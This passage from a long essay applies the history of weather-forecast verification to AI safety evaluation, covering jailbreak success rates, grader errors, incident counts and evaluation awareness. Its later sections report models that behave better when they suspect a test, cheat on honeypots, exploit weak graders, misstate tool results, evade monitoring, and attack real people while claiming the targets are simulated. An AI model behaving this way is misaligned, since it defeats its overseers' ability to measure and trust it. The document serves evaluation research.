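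Clayton wanted verifiers to state in advance how much latitude they would allow, "so as to eliminate entirely the influence of personal judgment". By 1892 Hazen was recommending nearly the opposite, that an expert should judge each forecast from the map the forecaster had used and ignore later maps. Hazen's method would assess the forecaster's reasoning, but not whether that reasoning predicted tornadoes.

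### How a warning can produce its own confirmation

The US National Weather Service began routinely verifying its severe-storm warnings in 1979. *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program* (Hales, 1987) compares the four years up to 1979 with the next four. Reports of severe thunderstorms rose by 86% nationwide, an increase of more than 10,000. They rose by 209% in Ohio but did not change in Mississippi, a difference that is hard to attribute to the weather.

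The clearest case was the office in Columbia, Missouri. In 1980 its staff began phoning civil defence agencies and police departments after storms to ask about damage. Reports from its counties rose by 330%, compared with 62% in the rest of the state. Columbia had also acquired a new radar, a new manager and better-trained volunteer spotters, so the calls were not the only possible cause. Lincoln County, on the plains of Colorado, was at the other extreme, with 205 warnings and four reports of severe weather in the first four years. Hales thought that many warnings in the area were probably right but that too few people lived there to confirm them.

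Searching for reports makes the record more complete, but it distorts the scores if the search focuses on places that received warnings. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *NWS's Verification System for Severe and Hazardous Weather Forecasting Needs Modernization* (1998) describes local offices making further calls within 24 hours to spotters in counties that had received a warning but sent no report.

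Suppose an office issues 100 warnings, 60 of them correct, and misses another 40 severe storms. People report half of all severe storms without being asked, and 90% if the office calls to ask.

| | True counts | No search | Search after warnings only | Search everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 30 | 54 | 54 |
| False alarms | 40 | 70 | 46 | 46 |
| Misses | 40 | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% | 73% | 60% |
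| False-alarm ratio | 40% | 70% | 46% | 46% |
| Critical success index | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

When an office searches for events only after it has issued a warning, its measured false-alarm ratio gets closer to the true value, but its measured hit rate rises well above the true value, because the office finds a larger share of the events it warned about than of the events it missed. Searching equally thoroughly everywhere corrects the hit rate.

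The counting rules could magnify this. In the system Hales described, the hit rate counted storm reports and the false-alarm ratio counted warned counties, so one warned county could add several hits but at most one false alarm. NSSL, the US government's severe storms laboratory, gives an example of a warning that adds either one hit or seven, depending on how many reports come in.

The Inspector General considered the service's statistics mostly valid, but found the records of events subjective and uneven in quality. *How Severe Storm Reports Are Increasing* (McCarthy and Schaefer, 2007) found that reports had risen nearly 70% since the mid-1980s, and listed the emphasis on verification among several causes, along with mobile phones and spotter training. Storms in sparsely populated areas still went unreported, however. *Verified Weather Warnings* (2014), from a North Dakota state agency,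 reports that 46.6% of the previous year's 18,550 US severe-storm and tornado warnings had no confirming report, but notes that some of those storms did occur. Hales suggested a separate hit rate for only the most severe storms.

AI companies have the same difficulty when they review conversations flagged by a monitor. If reviewers read only those conversations, they can measure how many flags are right but learn nothing about misses. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave about 990,000 of every million cases unflagged, and five of those would be harmful. Reviewers who sampled the unflagged cases at random would have to read about 198,000, on average, to find one miss. They could find misses faster by reading cases that scored just below the threshold, but would then overlook any kind of harm that the detector rated as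 completely safe.

### Larger districts and easier quiet periods

In 1887 the head of the Signal Corps, Adolphus Greely, observed that a tornado's track was "almost infinitesimal" compared with the state it crossed. Ebert and Milne call this the scope problem. A forecast for a large area gives little information about any particular place in it, but narrowing the area makes the event rarer and will probably lead to more false alarms.

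Finley's base rate of 1.8% was for one district in one period. If his 18 districts had been independent, the chance of a tornado in at least one of them would have been

1 − (1 − 0.018)^18 ≈ 28%.

The real figure was probably lower because tornadoes come in outbreaks, but a forecast for all 18 districts together would hardly have been a rare-event forecast. Avalanche forecasters, who issue warnings for regions of at least 100 square kilometres, have the same problem when they describe probabilities in words. Ebert and Milne quote an explanation that a 1% chance of an avalanche on one slope could count as "likely", while a 10% chance across a whole region could count as "unlikely".

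The score also depends on which quiet periods are counted. Finley forecast for every district on a fixed schedule, so his correct negatives are easy to count. Modern forecasters issue a tornado warning only when they see a reason to. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, points out that somebody must define a condition, such as a particular radar pattern, before counting the many possible "no tornado" forecasts.

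The next table shows how much that condition can matter. All three columns keep Finley's 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses. The first keeps only 500 quiet periods, which we can imagine were stormy and included all his false alarms. The last adds 10,000 quiet periods so calm that nobody would have forecast a tornado.

| | 500 stormy quiet periods | Finley's 2,752 | 10,000 calm ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
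| Base rate | 9.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | 82.8% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Peirce skill score | 0.405 | 0.523 | 0.543 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.283 | 0.355 | 0.368 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Odds ratio | 7 | 45 | 214 |
| Critical success index | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.228 |

Adding calm periods lowers the false-alarm rate, which raises even Peirce's score. Gilbert noticed in 1884 that his own chance-corrected ratio rose slowly with the total number of cases. Only the critical success index is unaffected, because it leaves out correct negatives.

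Ebert and Milne would use scores that leave out the number of correct negatives only when that number is unknown or can't be properly defined. They think this is seldom the case in rare-event forecasting, but modern tornado warnings look like an exception.

### Scenarios and attempts in AI tests

The results of Gray Swan's cheating test also depend on which cases are chosen. Its December 2026 figures range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. If Gray Swan added 25 scenarios in which no model ever cheated, the figures would fall to 0.4% and 31.4%. The gap between the two models would halve, but one would still cheat about 79 times as often as the other. Ratios between models are therefore more informative here than the percentages, which don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. Even the ratios could change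 if the new scenarios prompted more cheating from some models than from others.

The number of attempts is also equivalent to the size of the district. Researchers who study jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a method gets a model to answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that these rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. They found that many published comparisons fail one or both conditions.

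In one comparison, a method that varied the model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89% against a version of Llama 2, and an older method had 31%. But the first method's rate allowed 392 responses to each request, and the second allowed one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tried the simplest possible method, sending each original request to another Llama 2 model 50 times with very random sampling. This succeeded on 83% of requests. An earlier study, which used a different grader, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against that model.

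The number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two methods on 50 requests to the model Vicuna. One led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and its rival had one. It trailed by 50 points when both could use up to five. (The change also reduced the first method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

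Success rates for one attempt and for 392 attempts can both be useful, because some people ask once and others keep trying. Readers need to know which rate a percentage describes.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

Excluding all the quiet periods causes a worse problem. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after an earthquake at L'Aquila killed 309 people. The seven had given no warning of it. The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the case to illustrate how the public often examines forecasts only after a catastrophe. They say that the best strategy for a forecaster judged this way is always to predict a catastrophe.

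A proper score does not prevent this. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a disaster is q and states p. If the Brier score counts only when the disaster happens, the expected penalty is

q × (1 − p)²,

which is lowest at p = 100% for any q above zero.

Suppose ten disasters occur in 1,000 days. A careful forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster on each of 100 risky days, which include all ten disasters, and 0% on the other 900. An alarmist gives a 99% chance every day.

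| | Brier score, ten disaster days | Brier score, all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 0.81 | 0.009 |
| Alarmist | 0.0001 | 0.970 |

If only the cases that ended in disaster are scored, a forecaster who always gives disaster a high probability will easily get the best score, which is the lowest. Selecting cases by their forecast avoids this problem. For example, an evaluator can take every forecast of 10% and check how often a disaster followed.

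Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated forecasts of a quantity such as rainfall or economic growth. The outcome followed a bell curve, and about a third of its variance was predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct probabilities. The "extremist" knew it too but shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations. A third forecaster always gave the long-run distribution.

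The forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the outcome exceed z?" over all values of z.

| | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The last column shows the remedy, a threshold-weighted score. It is

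∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 if not, and w(z) is the weight on that threshold. In the table, w is 1 for thresholds in the top 5% of the distribution and 0 for all others. This score concentrates on questions about extremes but asks them on every occasion, so the extremist also pays for the alarms on ordinary days.

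The remedy restores honest forecasting, but it may not distinguish well between forecasters. The perfect forecaster beats the long-run distribution by only 0.018 to 0.019. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one whose tails were too heavy. A significance test using the ordinary logarithmic score generally detected the difference at least as well as tests using weighted scores.

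Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a more basic limit. Let G be the true distribution and F another distribution with a heavier tail, and suppose a forecaster mixes a small share λ of F into G. For any proper score S that has finite expected values, the mixture's expected penalty exceeds the honest forecast's by at most

λ / (1 − λ) × (S(G, F) − S(F, F)),

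where S(G, F) is the expected penalty for stating G when F is true. This bound shrinks to zero as λ does. But however small λ is, the most extreme outcomes of the mixture follow F. Two forecasts can therefore disagree completely about the worst that can happen and still have almost the same expected score.

For example, suppose daily rainfall never exceeds 100 mm, and a forecaster adds a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 mm. This worsens the expected continuous ranked probability score by less than a billionth of a millimetre.

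This limit applies to properties such as the highest possible value, or how quickly probabilities fall in the far tail. It matters less for a question such as "what amount has a 1% chance of being exceeded?", because a suitable score can assess the answers. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper on forecasts from tables of data, notes the same limit and adds that rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

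### Incidents without a denominator

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable runs. The rate would be 190 per million if the cases came from 100,000 runs, but 0.19 per million if they came from 100 million.

The incident count would be hard to interpret even if the number of runs were known. An incident is listed only if somebody notices it and the company discloses it, so a company that searches harder, as the Columbia weather office did, will tend to publish more. Ranking companies by their published incidents would penalize those that look for problems and report them.

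Judging monitors by incidents alone runs into the forecaster's dilemma. A monitor that flagged every action would have caught all 19 incidents, and so would a commentator who predicted disaster before every release. Assessing either one also requires counting the alarms raised when nothing went wrong.

Incident reports are still valuable because one case proves that a failure can happen, and its details may show how to prevent it. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly note that adversarial testing can provide an "existence proof" without measuring a rate. Estimating the rate requires a known sample of cases, such as one from real traffic, and a reliable way to decide which of them were failures.

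### Errors by the grader

In a behavioural test, the grader does the job of Finley's reporting stations. Let H be the share of real failures that the grader catches and F the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly counts as failures. The expected measured rate is then

measured rate = H × true rate + F × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of cases, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, the grader catches nine of the ten failures and also flags about 100 harmless outputs. The measured failure rate is 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the reported failures are false alarms.

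| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of reported failures that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 1.18% | 85% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 52% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 1% |

Eliminating every failure would lower the measured rate only from 1.09% to 1.00%, and doubling the failures would raise it only to 1.18%. Either change could easily be hard to distinguish from noise. The same grader would be adequate for a model that fails half the time.

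Gray Swan's grader wrongly flags fewer than 1% of honest runs. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would be expected to report at least 1% for every model, and the lowest figure, GPT-6.2 Astra's, was 0.8%. But if the grader wrongly flags 0.8% of honest runs, Astra's true rate could be zero, while the highest figure, 62.8%, would hardly change.

Grading errors are more likely to affect the result when a test allows many attempts to get a harmful response and counts any success. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one success in 100 responses from a perfectly safe model. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. A grader that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A language model using more detailed criteria found successes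 for half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

Their comparison shows how much graders can disagree. One attack translates requests into languages uncommon in training data. Across three models, it succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to the language-model grader. Of the eight attacks, it ranked highest with the first two graders and lowest with the third.

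Disagreement between graders does not by itself show which one is wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the full set of responses. But they read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier had graded and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 were only translations. If translating a request does not count as fulfilling it, more than half of the classifier's successes on Vicuna were wrong.

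A grader may also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that both fail on 50% of requests, and a grader that is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of failures on the first system, with a false-alarm rate of 16%, and 90% on the second, with a false-alarm rate of 30%. An evaluator who checked only the grader's accuracy would miss this difference. In a similar real case, two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance, an error they rarely made on other models.

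Sometimes the error is in the definition of the event. An earlier jailbreak study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which it treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. Even a grader that follows its instructions perfectly on such requests may count answers as violations when they don't break the policy.

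If the grader's error rates are known, an evaluator can reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − F) / (H − F).

The divisor is the grader's Peirce score. The correction works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones, which require a very precise value of F, the rate at which the grader wrongly flags harmless outputs. Suppose the grader wrongly flagged ten of 1,000 harmless outputs in a test. The 95% range for F is then about 0.4% to 1.6%, so a measured failure rate of 1.09% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 0.8%.

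When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people check everything the grader flags, which means reading about 109 outputs in the example of 10,000. This removes most of the false alarms but doesn't find the one failure the grader missed. The evaluator can estimate how many failures the grader misses by testing it on known failures. These should preferably come from the same model, because Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each model and, where appropriate, each attack method.

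## When forecasters, developers and models adapt to the score

Even with complete counts and a reliable grader, a score can become misleading once people know about it, because they may change their behaviour in ways that raise the score without improving the forecasts. In AI evaluation, the model being tested may also recognise the test and behave differently during it.

### Weather services and their goals

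Clayton observed in 1889 that more specific forecasts are generally worth more but come true less often. A service that reports its percentage of correct forecasts can therefore gain by being vague. According to Murphy, Clayton complained two years later that existing methods gave a vague forecast that came true the same full credit as a precise one. No formula applied to the results can correct for this vagueness, because the forecaster has picked an easier question.

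A card was to mark each day's danger area on the weather map. Curtis similarly noticed that a larger card would probably cover more tornadoes, but might be less useful because it would also alarm more people who were in no danger.

Since 2011 the US National Weather Service has usually met its goal for false alarms in tornado warnings and missed its goals for hit rate and lead time. This is weak evidence that the goals changed forecasters' behaviour. Forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings, but complaints about false alarms after the Joplin tornado could explain that on their own. The goals for hit rate and lead time should have pushed the threshold down, and any effect they had was too small to prevent the rise.

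The way average warning time is calculated can give forecasters an incentive to withhold useful warnings. Suppose they warn of three tornadoes with 20, 16 and 3 minutes' notice, an average of 13 minutes. If the average covers only tornadoes with a warning, they could raise it to 18 by withholding the three-minute warning, although three minutes is enough time to reach a cellar. If a missed tornado counts as zero minutes, withholding that warning lowers the average to 12.

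Adapting to the score is sometimes useful. When the weather office in Columbia, Missouri, began phoning police departments after storms, its measured performance improved partly because the calls made the record of storms more complete.

### Developers and the tests they know

A weather service can change its forecasts but not the weather. Ebert and Milne call it "only a poor joke" for forecasters to say that more tornadoes would have given them a higher skill score. AI developers can change the events themselves, and safety training is meant to do so. In the shopping example, the developer is the man with the list, who should make his purchases match it, and the evaluator is the detective, who should record what he buys. The record becomes misleading if training corrects the model's behaviour only in the situations the evaluator tests.

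The best-documented case of developers adapting to a test involves a test of general ability, not safety. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous replies they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and retract scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

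The best of many scores tends to be too high, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and the measurement error in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants also differ in true quality, with the same standard deviation, the highest score will average about 28 points above the average variant's true quality, and half of that lead will be luck. Scoring the chosen variant again with new votes would remove the luck and keep the real improvement.

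The companies also had unequal access to the Arena's votes and conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, even limited additional data of this kind improved results on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on the Arena, by up to 112% in relative terms (equivalent to a win rate rising from 20% to about 42%). The experiment shows how much the data can help a developer prepare for similar questions, but it did not measure how much any company's position on the live leaderboard was inflated.

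Safety tests have the same weakness. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported that training Claude models on cases resembling a misbehaviour test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have overestimated the benefit of the training.

In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI explains that its standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", so it built harder ones from cases that its existing models did not handle well. Such a test is biased against the older models. In an extreme case, two models each fail on 1,000 prompts out of a million, with no overlap. A test built from the first model's failures would give it 0% and the second model 100%, although they are equally safe. Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is normally smaller.

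Training can also affect whether a model recognises a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, said that some alignment training had at least doubled how often a model showed awareness of being evaluated. In another model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version from the same training run. If training reduces misbehaviour in tests while making the model better at recognising them, the better score could mean that the model behaves better in general or only that it behaves better when it recognises a test.

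### The prophet and the djinn

Every score since 1884 has relied on the fact that storms do not respond to forecasts. Doolittle came close to saying this in 1885. He replaced Peirce's infallible prophet with a djinn "careful to fulfill a portion of" the forecasts, and had another djinn produce the remaining tornadoes at random.

Suppose the first djinn makes the weather obey a fraction j of the forecasts, and that elsewhere tornadoes occur at random with probability s. Then

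share of "tornado" forecasts followed by a tornado = j + (1 − j) × s

share of "no tornado" forecasts followed by a tornado = (1 − j) × s

and subtracting the second from the first leaves j. For Finley this is 0.271, the second factor in Doolittle's score. His table is therefore what one would expect if a prophet had made 52% of his forecasts, or if a djinn had arranged the weather to fit 27% of them. The four counts cannot show which. Readers choose the prophet because they already know that tornadoes do not obey the Signal Corps.

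An AI model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Proper scores do not correct for this, because they reward honest forecasts only about the events that are scored. If an evaluator correctly predicts that a model will misbehave in 1% of test runs, that forecast has the best expected Brier score of any single rate, even if the model misbehaves in 5% of cases in ordinary use.

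Equitable scores do not help either. They give no advantage to constant answers, such as refusing everything, but a model that refuses dangerous requests only when it recognises a test is not giving a constant answer. Its H − F on the test could be 1, the same as for a model that refuses dangerous requests everywhere.

A simple formula shows what evaluators would need to know. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model thinks it is being tested, and v the share of ordinary use in which it thinks so. Let a be its failure rate when it thinks it is being tested, and b its failure rate when it does not. Then

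rate in use − rate in tests = (r − v) × (b − a).

For example, suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of test runs and 5% of ordinary conversations, and fails 1% of the time when suspicious and 5% of the time otherwise. It will fail in 1.2% of test runs and 4.8% of ordinary conversations. If suspicion instead makes the model worse, with a at 5% and b at 1%, the two results change places and the test exaggerates the danger. Running more tests makes the estimate of the test rate more precise but does not reduce the difference. (The formula treats suspicion as all or nothing, and assumes that the situations are otherwise alike.)

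### What suspicion does to behaviour

Evaluators have published more about how often models suspect they are being tested than about how that suspicion affects their behavior. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in an AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and the figure would be more informative alongside how often the model considers the same possibility in ordinary use.

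*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in models from two other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic said in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo Research gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

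Anthropic also tried to measure whether suspecting a test affected what Mythos 5.2 did. An investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from automated audits. A judge then scored how clearly the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The judge found a clear enough connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. In the formula above, the 43% gives some idea of how often a and b might differ, but not of the sign of b − a.

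A more direct method is to run the same scenario with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a scenario that tempts an agent with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The added statement said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | With the line |
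|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model also cheated in almost none of the runs on most of the other honeypots. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Low cheating rates on honeypots may therefore be weak evidence about cheating elsewhere. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison in the table covers only one scenario.

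OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. Right and wrong descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

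These results may be less contradictory than they look. The line in the honeypot experiment mentioned a benchmark of "agent behaviour", which revealed that this was a test and hinted at its objective. An agent might push past a warning if it thinks the test measures persistence, but stop if it thinks the test measures caution. Evaluators should therefore record both whether a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for.

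Suspicion can also accompany serious misbehaviour. During one of AISI's cyber security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

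Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real use for a test can do real harm, and such failures also count towards its failure rate in use.

### Replaying real conversations

Building the test from real use can bring r closer to v. OpenAI does this by having a new model rewrite the last reply in recent conversations with its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in detail, using a slightly refined list of the misbehaviours that OpenAI studied in December 2025. It analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026.

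To check whether replayed conversations looked like tests, the researchers gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that someone might be overseeing or scoring it.

| Transcripts from GPT-5.2 | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
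| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

Peirce's score also applies here. If "test" is the warning, H − F is about 0.94 for traditional tests and about zero for replayed conversations, so the classifier could not tell replayed conversations from real use. It recognised most traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. It recognised ability tests as easily as safety tests, but a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it.

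The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less uniformly successful. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Knowingly making up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

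Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the system that replayed the conversations and the one that served real users. They estimate that without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

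For nine kinds of disallowed content, replaying could be compared with OpenAI's tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were for extremist content, where no model failed the tests and the prompts therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, replaying was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage for replaying.

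Replaying was also compared with a harder baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, much like the persistence forecasts for rain at Eskdalemuir. Replaying did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not on average, so the results did not support the main hypothesis that Williams and colleagues had registered. They used a form of the logarithmic score, which penalised the large underestimates of made-up facts and calculator hacking. Where the real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replaying had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases. It is therefore most useful when rates have changed, but nobody knows beforehand whether they have.

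The team followed good practice, but the scored forecasts were not strictly predictions made before release. The team registered a first set before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the results. They also corrected two errors after seeing the results. One correction strengthened the difficult-prompt baseline, and the other made the comparison with the previous model's rates less favourable to their own method.

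Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and use other systems, and letting an unreleased model act on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. This judge picked it 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses.

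Outside evaluators seldom have access to a company's conversations. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Outsiders can also study real use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%, and of evading monitoring in about another 2%. Such measurements avoid artificial tests, but they come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

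Replaying old conversations will miss problems that arise only in new kinds of use and, like any test of limited size, will usually miss very rare ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers search for failures.

Developers could also adapt to this method. The ChatGPT conversations in the study came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If a developer trained a model on the same conversations it later used for replay, the forecast could predict better behaviour than the model would show in new conversations. Developers could prevent this by keeping the training and replay conversations separate, or by replaying only conversations that took place after training ended.
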